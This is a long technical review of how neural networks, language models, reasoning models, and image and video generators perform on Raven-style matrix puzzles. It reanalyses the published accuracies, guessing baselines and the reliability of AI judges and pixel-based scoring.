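Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, removed entire relations from I-RAVEN. One training set had no matrices in which any attribute followed a progression. Another had no progression or arithmetic, which left only constant and distribute-three. Li trained a transformer on written descriptions of the panels and the networks CoPINet and DCNet on the pictures. The table compares their accuracy on relations included in and omitted from their training.

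| Network | One relation removed: familiar | One relation removed: missing | Two removed: familiar | Two removed: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (text) | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet (pictures) | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet (pictures) | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

The transformer's failure on the missing relations must lie in its reasoning. It can't have come from misreading a size or a shape, since the text gives each as a number that also occurred in training. Having fewer examples doesn't explain it either, because the transformer stayed above 90% on familiar relations.

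Guessing could produce almost the same score as 47.0%, even if the transformer never worked out a progression. On the layout with one object, it would solve 42.9% of the puzzles with one relation removed and 33.9% with two if it got every familiar relation right and picked at random between the two values on offer for each attribute with a missing relation. This estimate assumes that the test puzzles are the matrices removed from training and that all four relations are equally common. The transformer's actual scores on this layout were 45.3% and 33.9%.

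Li also reports that, for one object with progression left out of training, the transformer got 96.88% of the answer's individual tokens right but only 45.31% of complete choices. Li explains that candidates often differ in only one or two tokens. The token figure is probably a misprint for 86.88%, because the error rate beside it is 13.1%, and the two figures add up to 100% in the other six layouts. Even so, a network can get most of an answer right and miss the one value that depends on the relation left out of training.

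The two picture networks did better on the relations they had seen in training after Li removed a second relation from the training set, most likely because fewer relations are easier to tell apart. A high score after training on a narrow set of rules can therefore simply reflect an easier task.

### Training that requires transfer

In all these tests, training never rewards a network for applying a relation to a new attribute. Training on VAD, a 2019 set of two-row puzzles, does reward this. For example, the first row might show a progression in the number of shapes, and the second row then has to show a progression in a different attribute, such as the colour of lines. A network therefore has to separate the relation from the attribute to solve even the training puzzles.

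Basioti and colleagues trained GenVP on both VAD and PGM, and it scored much higher on VAD. On extrapolation, it scored 80.1% on VAD and 16.2% on PGM. In two other VAD tests, the second row's rule governed an attribute that it never governed in training. GenVP scored 76.3% when that attribute was line type and 79.6% when it was shape colour, compared with 17.6% and 12.8% on the closest PGM equivalents. RAISE, which learned almost nothing from PGM, scored between 60.0% and 63.8% on the same three VAD tests.

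VAD is also easier because each puzzle has only one relation and four candidates instead of eight, so guessing gives 25%. The held-out attributes may also have carried rules in the first row during training. These differences could account for some of the gap, but the scores are far enough above 25% to suggest that a network's training data matters as much as its architecture.

A network that has trained on ordinary puzzles can also learn a new kind of pattern from a few examples. Małkiński and Mańdziuk added a pattern of lines, with its own rules, to I-RAVEN's puzzles. With 1/64 of the training set, about 650 matrices, a network called DRNet scored 26.1% without earlier training and 76.7% when it had already trained on ordinary I-RAVEN. Every answer set contained at least one wrong candidate that differed from the right one only in its lines, so a network that ignored the lines would have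 scored at most about 50%. But five of the nine networks they tested this way gained little from earlier training, or did worse with it, on at least some sizes of training set.

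## Language models completing matrices written as text

Every network described so far trained on puzzles like those in its test. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 train on a large, varied collection of text, mostly from the web, by predicting what comes next. If such a model can complete a matrix without practising on matrices, it must have learned something useful about rules elsewhere. But researchers can't search its training text for copies, as they did with GenRAVEN, so they have to use puzzles that are unlikely to be in it.

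### Turning panels into brackets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote Raven-style matrices as digits. Each panel becomes a pair of brackets, and each place inside the brackets has its own rule. Here is an illustration in the same format, with two rules:

```
[5 2] [9 7] [4 8]
[4 7] [8 8] [3 2]
[3 8] [7 2] [
```

The left-hand digits fall by one from each row to the next, so the missing panel starts with 2. The right-hand digits are 2, 7 and 8 in every row, in changing order, so the other missing digit is 7 and the answer is "2 7".

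The text of each matrix ends just after an opening bracket, so GPT-3 can fill in the missing panel by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. The researchers gave it no instructions or solved examples, and kept whatever it wrote before the next closing bracket as its answer.

Like GenRAVEN's integers, the digits remove the need for vision, but these puzzles lack GenRAVEN's noise from ungoverned attributes. Every digit in the puzzle above follows a rule, so only one answer is correct, whereas the worked GenRAVEN matrix has 4.6 × 10¹⁶ correct panels. Exact match is therefore a fair way to mark the answer, and a random answer would almost never be right.

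People seem to find the puzzles about as hard with digits as with pictures. The 40 students who attempted the digit puzzles made about as many errors as 80 people in an earlier study made on Raven's standard picture test.

Familiarity with number sequences such as 3, 5, 7, which are common in ordinary text, is unlikely to explain GPT-3's success, because progressions were the hardest rules for it. On puzzles with two rules, its odds of a correct answer were about 14 times lower if at least one rule was a progression, while the students' odds were about 2.4 times lower.

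### GPT-3 against 40 students

In a study published in a psychology journal in 2023, Webb and colleagues tested the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022. On average, it did better than the students on every type of problem, both when writing the answer and when choosing from eight candidates. Its odds of being right were 1.9 times the students' for written answers and 6.3 times for multiple choice, although the best student solved every problem. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

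In some puzzles with OR, AND or XOR, each digit kept its place from panel to panel, while in others the program shuffled the digits. Shuffling roughly halved the students' odds of a correct answer but cut GPT-3's about 17-fold. When the digits line up, a solver can work place by place without treating each panel as a set. The diffusion models trained on GenRAVEN had similar trouble with logical rules that require pooling information across a whole panel.

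### Moving the gap

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the puzzles in two ways that should not matter to a solver who understands the rules. They put the gap at a random place in the matrix or replaced the digits with other symbols. About 300 people and two OpenAI models from June 2023 answered these puzzles.

| | Original digits | Gap moved | Symbols |
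|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original puzzles but fell far behind them when the gap moved. Moving the gap probably had a larger effect than the table shows. If all nine places were equally likely, one in nine of the altered puzzles still had its gap at the bottom right, as in the originals. If GPT-4 solved 81% of those, it solved only about 44% of the others.

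Unlike the autoregressive networks trained on GenRAVEN, GPT-4 reads the whole matrix before it fills the gap, so it had all the information it needed. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could locate the gap in a simple matrix. GPT-4 located it correctly in all nine positions, and GPT-3.5 did so in six.

When the gap was moved, the models' accuracy fell substantially on every type of problem, including those without logical rules, while people did no worse than before. A moved gap can have several correct answers under a logical rule, but that can't be the main reason the models did worse.

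The symbols had much less effect, but they are a weaker test than they appear. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out progressions, which had been hard for GPT-3, and this changed the mix of puzzles. When they compared only the problem types that appeared in both sets, the models did slightly worse with symbols on logic problems and about the same on the rest.

### The dispute over counting

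Lewis and Mitchell also tested another of the original tasks, letter-string analogies. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", "i j k l" should become "i j k m". They rearranged the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and gave the new order along with the problem. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%.

Webb's group had already replied to earlier critics who used rearranged alphabets. As Lewis and Mitchell summarise it, the group attributed the models' failures to poor counting, arguing that a solver must first work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code converted the letters to positions and matched or beat people on several types of problem. It was less successful at sorting letters or repairing a sequence.

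Lewis and Mitchell answer that people can see which letter comes after another without knowing that the first is the 21st in the alphabet. GPT-4 could do this too, since it named the next letter in the rearranged alphabets every time they asked. Their answer is persuasive for the simple problems, and GPT-4's success with code shows only that it could solve some of them in another way.

Counting can't explain the result with the moved gap, because a row that reads 6, gap, 6 under a constant rule requires no counting. A better defence of the models would be that both had to answer at once. Lewis and Mitchell asked for the answer "as briefly as possible" and did not test models trained to write out their reasoning first, so their results apply to quick answers from models of 2023.

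### Longer rows and larger numbers

I-RAVEN-X tests both kinds of model. Camposampiero and colleagues kept I-RAVEN's four relations and its layout of one object per panel, with each object described by three numbers. They lengthened the rows from three panels to ten and widened the range of values from 10 to 100 or 1,000. In one puzzle, the second number falls by one with each panel of the last row, from 35 to 27, so the missing value is 26. Under an addition rule, the value in the last panel is the sum of the nine before it.

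The table compares two ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write thousands of words of working before they answer. "All" is the share of puzzles solved, and "sums" is the share of correct values among attributes governed by addition or subtraction.

| Model | I-RAVEN, 10 values: all | Sums | Ten panels, 100 values: all | Sums | Ten panels, 1,000 values: all | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
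| Llama-3 70B (2024) | 85.0% | 45.0% | 73.0% | 2.6% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 25.1% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (January 2025) | 86.6% | 74.4% | 77.6% | 53.2% | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 92.6% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 63.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 80.6% | 74.8% | 84.0% | 67.7% | 82.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, small version (January 2025) | 78.4% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 52.9% | 72.0% | 54.4% |

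The ordinary models had a good deal of help. The researchers asked them about each attribute separately, seven times, and took a majority vote, for a total of 21 queries per puzzle. Separate questions make the puzzle easier because they reveal that each attribute has its own rule. GPT-4's score on I-RAVEN fell from 93.2% to 74.8% when it had to handle the attributes together. The reasoning models received each puzzle once, with all the attributes together.

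Camposampiero and colleagues emphasise arithmetic. Averaged over Llama-3 and GPT-4, arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3% on I-RAVEN to 4.4% on matrices with ten panels and 1,000 values. For R1 and o3-mini at high effort, it fell only from 80.5% to 63.0%.

These two pairs of figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The reasoning models chose among eight candidates, in which each attribute has only two possible values, so a random choice gets a sum right half the time. The ordinary models apparently wrote the values themselves, since otherwise they could hardly have scored 0.4% and 8.4%. Suppose a reasoning model works out a share k of the sums and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

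a = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 80.5% corresponds to k = 61%, and 63.0% to k = 26%. On this estimate, the reasoning models worked out fewer than half as many sums on the harder puzzles, a much steeper decline than the drop in published accuracy. They still held up much better than the ordinary models.

Guessing also explains how Llama-3 could solve 74.2% of puzzles while getting almost no sums right. Shape never follows an arithmetic rule, and size and colour each do so about a quarter of the time. A model that handled all the other rules perfectly, and had to pick at random between two values for each sum, would solve

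(3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2)² ≈ 77%

of the puzzles. A score in the mid-seventies is therefore what a complete failure at addition and subtraction looks like in this test.

The same calculation works for the reasoning models. If o3-mini at medium effort got 60.8% of the arithmetic rules right and made no mistakes on the other rules, it would solve about 81.4% of the puzzles with 1,000 values. It solved 81.0%. So longer rows and larger numbers caused errors almost entirely in arithmetic. The models could still handle constant, progression and distribute-three rules, even though a distribute-three rule now involved ten different values.

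The rows got longer and the range of values widened at the same time, so the comparison with I-RAVEN can't separate their effects. Only the step from 100 to 1,000 values changes the range alone. At that step, GPT-4's accuracy on sums fell from 25.1% to 8.4%, while R1 and o3-mini changed little, except that o3-mini improved at medium effort. With the largest numbers, o3-mini wrote nearly three times as much at high effort as at medium effort but got the same share of sums right.

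### Uncertain attributes

A system that works from pictures may pick up irrelevant details or get a size wrong. Camposampiero and colleagues imitated both problems in the puzzles with 1,000 values. They included up to ten extra attributes with random values, and they replaced each number in the real attributes with three neighbouring values and their probabilities. For example, 917 might be replaced with 916 (21%), 917 (53%) and 918 (26%).

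| Puzzles | o3-mini: all | Sums | DeepSeek R1: all | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added uncertainty | 81.0% | 60.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |
| One irrelevant attribute | 76.0% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 55.2% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 45.6% | 77.0% | 53.6% |
| Blurred values | 75.6% | 53.2% | 63.0% | 46.4% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes and blurred values | 17.0% | 41.1% | 23.2% | 45.3% |

Adding irrelevant attributes lowered o3-mini's accuracy more than R1's, while blurring had a larger effect on R1. Most of R1's drop from irrelevant attributes came when the first one was added. With both changes together, the two models scored not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

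Unlike the earlier errors, the additional failures in that collapse must have come mainly from the easier rules, where longer rows and larger numbers had barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy on sums was already around or below the 50% guessing rate when only one of the changes was present, and it fell only a little further.

A solver can complete the blurred puzzles in the table without considering several uncertain outcomes at once. The true value always has a probability of at least 51%, so picking the most likely of each three values recovers the original matrix exactly. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that the models can't consider several uncertain outcomes at once, but the models failed to find or carry out this simple step reliably, which is a different weakness.

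The researchers acknowledge that the length of the puzzles may be part of the problem. The 29 context panels normally contain 87 numbers. With ten extra attributes and three values for each, they would contain 1,131, each with its own probability. Some of o3-mini's failures may also come from reaching the token limit, since it used an average of 18,482 of the 25,000 tokens allowed. But R1 used only 7,147 and did almost as badly.

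### Choosing an answer and writing one

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) introduced NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from psychology. One of them is a text matrix whose panels are strings of letters, digits and symbols. The rows follow one rule and the columns another. A rule might require an even number of vowels, characters in alphabetical order, or strings that get longer by two characters at each step.

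The models answered 200 puzzles in two formats, choosing from eight candidates or writing the missing string. The program stores the requirements for the missing panel and accepts any string that meets them, so a written answer doesn't have to match the original. All ten models date from 2025, and 2026 models may score much higher.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
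| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 46.0% | −12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.0% | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning off) | 56.0% | 38.5% | −17.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 49.5% | −1.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning off) | 69.0% | 55.5% | −13.5 |
| o4-mini | 45.0% | 41.0% | −4.0 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 17.0% | −15.0 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | 0.0% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 57.0% | +8.5 |

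With 200 puzzles, chance alone could produce a difference of several points. In all four cases with a large difference, the model did better on multiple choice. Three models did better with written answers, but by less than nine points. Those three results are still surprising, because guessing scores 12.5% on multiple choice and almost nothing on written answers. Written answers may be easier in one respect, since many strings are correct and a model that has found the rules can construct any of them.

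Switching off the models' reasoning had very different effects on the two formats. Haznitrama and colleagues tried this with four models that normally reason before answering:

| Model | Multiple choice, with reasoning | Without | Written answer, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 69.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 63.5% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
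| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All four models became much better at choosing, but only Grok 4.1 Fast improved noticeably at writing. Haznitrama and colleagues think long reasoning leads the models to overcomplicate a choice among a few options. GLM 4.5V's score of 3.5% is far below the guessing rate, so it probably also often failed to give a usable answer.

The candidates alone may also be enough to identify the correct answer. The program makes each distractor by altering the correct string, much as RAVEN's did with pictures, so the correct answer may be the one that most resembles the others. A model that answers immediately could use this resemblance without finding the rules. Nobody has reported a test with the candidates alone, which would settle the matter. Until then, the written answers are the better evidence. GLM 4.5V scored 46.0% when choosing an answer and 0.0% when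 writing one, which is a good reason to distrust the multiple-choice scores.

The written format has its own weakness, because strings have so many countable properties that several rules may fit the visible panels. The checker accepts only the rules on its list, so it may reject defensible answers. For example, GPT-5 inferred that a panel needed six vowels and wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has six if capitals count. The stored rules required five lower-case vowels and four capital letters, but the string has only four lower-case vowels.

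With hints about the kinds of rule to look for, GPT-5's score on written answers rose from 60.5% to 72.0%, the highest of any model. This fits the idea that GPT-5 had struggled partly because it did not know which properties mattered. Across all ten models, however, the hints had no reliable effect. In a small trial, nine people scored about the same on average when choosing answers as when writing them.

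Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models 140 multiple-choice picture puzzles from RAVEN. GPT-5 solved 27.9% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 40.0%, whereas people solved more than 80% in the original RAVEN study. Most of the models did worse on pictures than on text, but Qwen3-VL-235B scored about the same on both and had the best picture score, 49.3%. The picture puzzles have different rules from the text ones, so the gap between the two scores doesn't isolate the difficulty of seeing.

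## Image and video models drawing the missing panel

A language model can answer a matrix puzzle with two digits, but an image generator has to draw the panel. It has to identify what the context panels show, work out the rule and render the result, and it can fail at any of these steps. In the opening example, each row keeps its shape and any panel of squares is a correct answer. A model could mistake the squares for circles, decide that the rule is about colour, or correctly settle on squares but draw a shape with five corners. We often can't tell from the wrong panel alone which mistake the model made.

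Like the language models, the image and video models are general-purpose systems that receive a puzzle and a written instruction. The makers of the commercial models don't disclose their training data, so it may have included Raven-style puzzles.

### 326 matrices without answer options

*Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RIG-BENCH, a set of 2,000 puzzles that a model must answer with an image. The puzzles range from visual analogies to chemical reaction diagrams, and 326 are matrices from an older multiple-choice set called MaRs-VQA. The researchers withheld the answer options, showed each model a grid with one cell missing, and asked for a picture of that cell alone, without labels or borders. Each model had one attempt per puzzle.

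| Model | Type | Score on matrices (0–100) | Share solved that would fit the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | commercial image | 57.6 | 35–58% |
| GPT Image 1 | commercial image | 36.9 | 3–37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview | commercial image | 36.7 | 3–37% |
| FLUX.2 | open image | 34.3 | 0–34% |
| Qwen-Image | open image | 18.3 | 0–18% |
| Emu3.5 | open image | 18.0 | 0–18% |
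| VBVR-Wan2.2 | open video | 17.9 | 0–18% |
| Wan2.2 | open video | 16.8 | 0–17% |
| BAGEL | open image | 15.8 | 0–16% |

The last column is an estimate, needed because the score is not an accuracy. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, compares each drawing with the correct panel and gives it 0 to 5 marks each for visual quality, structural alignment and correct reasoning. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score is

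20 × (0.15 × quality + 0.20 × structure + 0.65 × reasoning)

A clean, well-structured panel with the wrong content can get scores of 5, 5 and 0, which makes 35 out of 100. Six of the nine models scored lower.

A model's score gives a rough range for the share of matrices it solved, assuming that correct panels get full marks and wrong ones get nothing for reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 57.6, would have solved (57.6 − 35) / 65 ≈ 35% of the matrices if its wrong panels were otherwise perfect, and 57.6% if they got no marks at all. The same calculation gives a range of 3% to 37% for GPT Image 1. These ranges are only a guide because the judge can also give partial marks for reasoning.

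In a pilot on 66 puzzles from the benchmark, three participants drew the answer or found a matching picture on the web, and 92.9% of their answers were correct. But the puzzles came evenly from eleven categories, so only about six were matrices.

The video models' scores are the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues used the last frame of each clip as the answer, so a clip that began with the whole matrix had to end with a single panel. This is an odd task for a video model, and a low score may result more from the format than from a failure to learn the rule.

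VBVR-Wan2.2 is a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on 500,000 examples of visual puzzles, from a collection whose abstraction category includes Raven-style matrices. According to *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), this training raised its score on new kinds of abstraction puzzle from 0.405 to 0.768, on a scale from 0 to 1. On RIG-BENCH's matrices, however, it scored only one point more than the original Wan2.2.

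### Telling the model the answer

Liu and colleagues tested four systems on the same 200 puzzles in four ways to find out where the models fail. Each system answered in text, drew the answer directly, drew it from its own text answer, and drew it from a description of the correct answer. Two of the systems combine a language model, Qwen3.5, with a separate image generator.

| System | Direct image | Image from own text | Image from correct answer | Text answer | Integration gap |
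|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 52.7 | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.5 with Emu3.5 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 9.5% |
| BAGEL | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 41.3 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 37.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 49.9 | 4.5% |

The text answers have their own marking scheme, so only the three image columns are comparable.

Qwen-Image-Edit scored about the same whether it had to work out the answer, received Qwen3.5's answer or received the correct one, so better reasoning alone is unlikely to help it much. Emu3.5 gained 13.4 points when given Qwen3.5's answers and 19.3 when given the correct ones, so its low score when it generates images directly comes largely from failing to work out the answer.

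None of the four systems averaged more than 64, even when given a written description of the correct answer. Drawing is therefore a large part of the difficulty, although a description can also leave out details that the judge looks for. Gemini scored 2.5 points higher with its own answer than with the correct one, but that difference is too small to mean much on 200 puzzles.

The last column shows how often a system answered correctly in text and drew the correct answer when told what it was, but failed when it had to do both at once. Liu and colleagues call this the integration gap and point out that separate tests of reasoning and drawing would count such puzzles as solved. The gap covers between 9 and about 20 of the 200 puzzles.

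Some of this gap would appear even without any problem of integration, because image generators don't draw the same picture every time. Suppose a model always finds the answer and draws it correctly in 70% of attempts, with or without a description. It would then succeed with the description and fail without it on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the puzzles. Generating several drawings per puzzle would show how much of the gap is due to chance. The gap in the two combined systems also has a simpler explanation, because the language model that gave the correct text answer presumably had no part in the direct image.

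The pass mark of 3 out of 5 may also be lenient. If it applies to the weighted score, a perfectly drawn panel can pass with only 2 out of 5 for reasoning.

### Which step fails on matrices

The 200 puzzles cover all eleven categories, so the results provide little evidence about matrices in particular. A smaller test of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image has separate results for matrices. Liu and colleagues asked the model to describe each puzzle without solving it, then to give the answer in text, and compared both with its original drawing. The model described 93% of the matrices adequately and gave the right text answer for 54% of those. When the text answer was right, 75% of the drawings passed.

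Multiplying these rates (0.93 × 0.54 × 0.75) gives about 38% of matrices passing all three steps. Most of the losses come at the second step, working out the answer. The test used only 100 puzzles in total, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of 14 matrices, in which case one more success or failure would have moved them by several points. A description can also pass while missing the one detail that the rule governs, such as a slight rotation. The model would then fail at the second step because of an omission at the first.

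Giving the model a drawing function is another way to separate the steps. In *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2025), language models received 1,200 matrices from RAVEN-FAIR without answer options and called such a function to produce the missing panel. Because the function renders the panel, a wrong result points to an error in reading the matrix, in reasoning or in the instructions to the function.

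Even when the picture is right, the image generator may not have done the reasoning. A commercial service can pass the request through a language model first, and that model might solve the puzzle. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a study of Google's Veo 3, therefore tested whether a language model could solve key tasks from the input image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do so reliably, which makes it more likely that the video model did the reasoning.

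Asking for a text answer first also improved the drawings, raising Gemini's average by 7.4 points and BAGEL's by 6.1. When the models reviewed and redrew their pictures twice, Gemini gained 9.4 points but BAGEL lost 3.2.

### How far to trust an AI judge

An exact rule checker needs a list of the objects in a panel, and a drawn panel does not come with one, so most of these benchmarks rely on an AI judge.

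Liu and colleagues compared their judge with twelve people who rated the nine models' answers to 500 puzzles. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.766 across all categories. On matrices it was 0.627, so the judge's scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The judge ranked the nine models in the same order as the people did, so it doesn't seem to have favoured the other Gemini models. Its scores are much better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether a particular panel is correct.

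In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes such judges make. Three strong judges all gave at least 0.80 out of 1 to an answer showing a ball of the wrong colour. In another puzzle, judges overlooked changes in the size and colour of circles that should have stayed the same. In a pattern-completion puzzle, they gave a correct answer as little as 0.24. Depending on the judge, between 55% and 93% of scores changed when the researchers reran it on the same videos, even with the randomness setting at zero, though no score changed by more than 0.22.

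As an alternative, Xu and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of 100 tasks. Each program finds the objects in a picture by their colours and outlines, measures properties such as shape, position and number, and checks these against the solution. When people voted on pairs of videos, the programs agreed with just over 60% of individual votes, GPT-5.5 with 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52%. The researchers put the highest achievable agreement at 77%, because people don't always agree with each other.

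The difference also matters when the scores are used for training. Xu and colleagues took a video model with an overall score of 0.470 and trained one copy with rewards from the programs and another with rewards from an AI judge. The copy trained with the programs reached 0.548, while the one trained with the AI judge reached 0.508, barely more than the 0.503 from ordinary training on the same puzzles.

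### Similar pictures, different answers

Image-similarity measures don't need a judge, but they compare the drawing with a single reference picture. Two common ones, DINO and CLIP, use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers and measure how closely the lists match. A wrong panel can score well on both because it usually has the same background, line style and kind of shapes as the right one.

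Liu and colleagues conclude that similarity does not track correct reasoning, and the video models are their best evidence. These figures cover all the puzzles that each model could attempt:

| Model | DINO | CLIP | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 21.6 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 0.58 | 0.79 | 64.6 |
| BAGEL | 0.44 | 0.70 | 16.7 |

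VBVR-Wan2.2 would rank first in the benchmark if the only measure were similarity to the correct picture. Liu and colleagues explain that successive frames of a video change little, so the last frame often stays close to the correct picture even if the reasoning is wrong. In a maze task, for instance, the correct picture is the original maze with a red line added, so a model that changes nothing still gets a high similarity score.

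The conclusion is less clear for the seven image generators. The three that the judge scored highest also have the highest similarity, in the same order. Similarity seems to reflect large differences in ability between models of the same type, but it can't be used to determine whether a given panel follows the rule.

### Sora 2 and fifteen Raven puzzles

In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, Deng (2025) gave six video models 15 Raven-style matrices each. The models had to produce a video ending with the completed puzzle. OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 11 of the 15 (73%), and Luma Ray 2 solved none. The six models averaged 42.2%.

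Fifteen puzzles are too few for a precise figure. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n puzzles, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Sora 2 solved 11 of 15 puzzles, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 89%. It might solve about half of such puzzles or almost nine in ten. The interval applies only to puzzles made by the same program.

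That program uses simple rules. The shape changes from triangle to square to circle, the number of objects rises from one to three, a figure turns 90 degrees at each step, or the colour goes from red to blue to green. Some puzzles combine several of these rules. If every row runs through the same sequence, as these examples suggest, a model could solve many puzzles by copying the panel above the gap. Sora 2 did well on shapes and numbers but had trouble with rotations and combined rules, for which Deng gives no separate scores.

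A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as a success. The human ratings agreed closely with those of an AI judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.949 across all five kinds of task in the study. This is much higher than the agreement on RIG-BENCH, but the videos were easier to judge because many were obvious failures and each puzzle had one definite answer.

### Passing by pixels

Two of the pattern tasks in *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) resemble Raven's. In sequence completion, the model fills in the missing panels of a row of black arrows, dots or stripes. In analogies, the model is given an example of one object changing into another and has to change a third object in the same way. The benchmark uses an AI judge only for visually simple tasks because the judge often misread small cells and thin lines in grids.

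A sequence passes if more than 90% of the pixels in the target region are right. An analogy passes if the mean squared difference from the correct picture is below 0.1. In a third task, rule following, the model colours the cells of a grid according to the examples, and every cell must be right. Each model gets five attempts at each puzzle and needs to succeed only once.

| Model | Sequences | Analogies | Rule following | Published total | Total implied by the three tasks |
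|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0% | 20% | 48% | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Hailuo-02 | 15% | 10% | 40% | 32.7% | 25.5% |
| Vidu Q2 | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 20% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Seedance 1.0 Lite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column assumes 20 sequences, 10 analogies and 25 rule-following puzzles, the numbers that best fit the published percentages. For three models, the task scores don't add up to the published total. Sora 2's total corresponds to 22 solved puzzles, but its task scores account for only 14. If the other eight were sequences, its score on that task would be 40%, so the published 0% is poor evidence that Sora 2 can't continue a pattern.

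The pixel rule can also pass wrong answers and reject acceptable ones. Suppose the target region is one white cell and the answer is a black dot a third as wide as the cell. The dot covers about 8.7% of the cell, so a blank cell gets 91.3% of the pixels right and passes. If the answer is instead a pattern of black and white stripes, each ten pixels wide, and the model draws them two pixels too far to the right, about 20% of the pixels are wrong. The panel fails, although most people would accept it.

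Luo and colleagues found that their pass and fail decisions matched human ones 97% of the time on average. High agreement is easier to reach when most attempts fail, as they did on these two tasks. If only one video in twenty is correct, a scorer that rejects everything agrees with people 95% of the time.

Some failures are unrelated to the rule. Seedance tended to decorate plain diagrams, and once turned a noughts-and-crosses board into a chessboard with pieces on it. Luo and colleagues suspect that training on visually rich videos leads models to treat a sparse picture as unfinished. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes a similar problem with Sora 2, which deleted a symbol as instructed but then rearranged the others. In a matrix, such changes could spoil the context panels as well as the answer.

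The frames before the last one don't reliably show how the model found its answer either. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a mouse walks through walls to reach the cheese at the end of a maze. Longer videos didn't consistently improve the results, even though they might seem to give a model more time to work.

### Newer models

Several of the models in these tests now have successors. Xu and colleagues tested some of these successors in August 2026 on two sets of abstraction puzzles, which include inducing patterns and completing shapes and symmetries. Their programs score results from 0 to 1. Not all of the puzzles are matrices, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

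| Model | Earlier version tested above | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | the same model as Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.674 | 0.751 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | – | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| GPT-Image-2 | GPT Image 1 | 0.593 | 0.540 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 1.0 Lite | 0.439 | 0.501 |
| Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.0 | 0.358 | 0.414 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image | 0.350 | 0.463 |
| Kling Video 3.0 | Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 0.277 | 0.399 |

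RIG-BENCH used GPT Image 1, although GPT-Image-2 had come out five months earlier, in April 2026. Newer versions aren't always better at these puzzles, though. In Deng's test, Veo 3.0 solved 47% of all the tasks and Veo 3.1 solved 35%.

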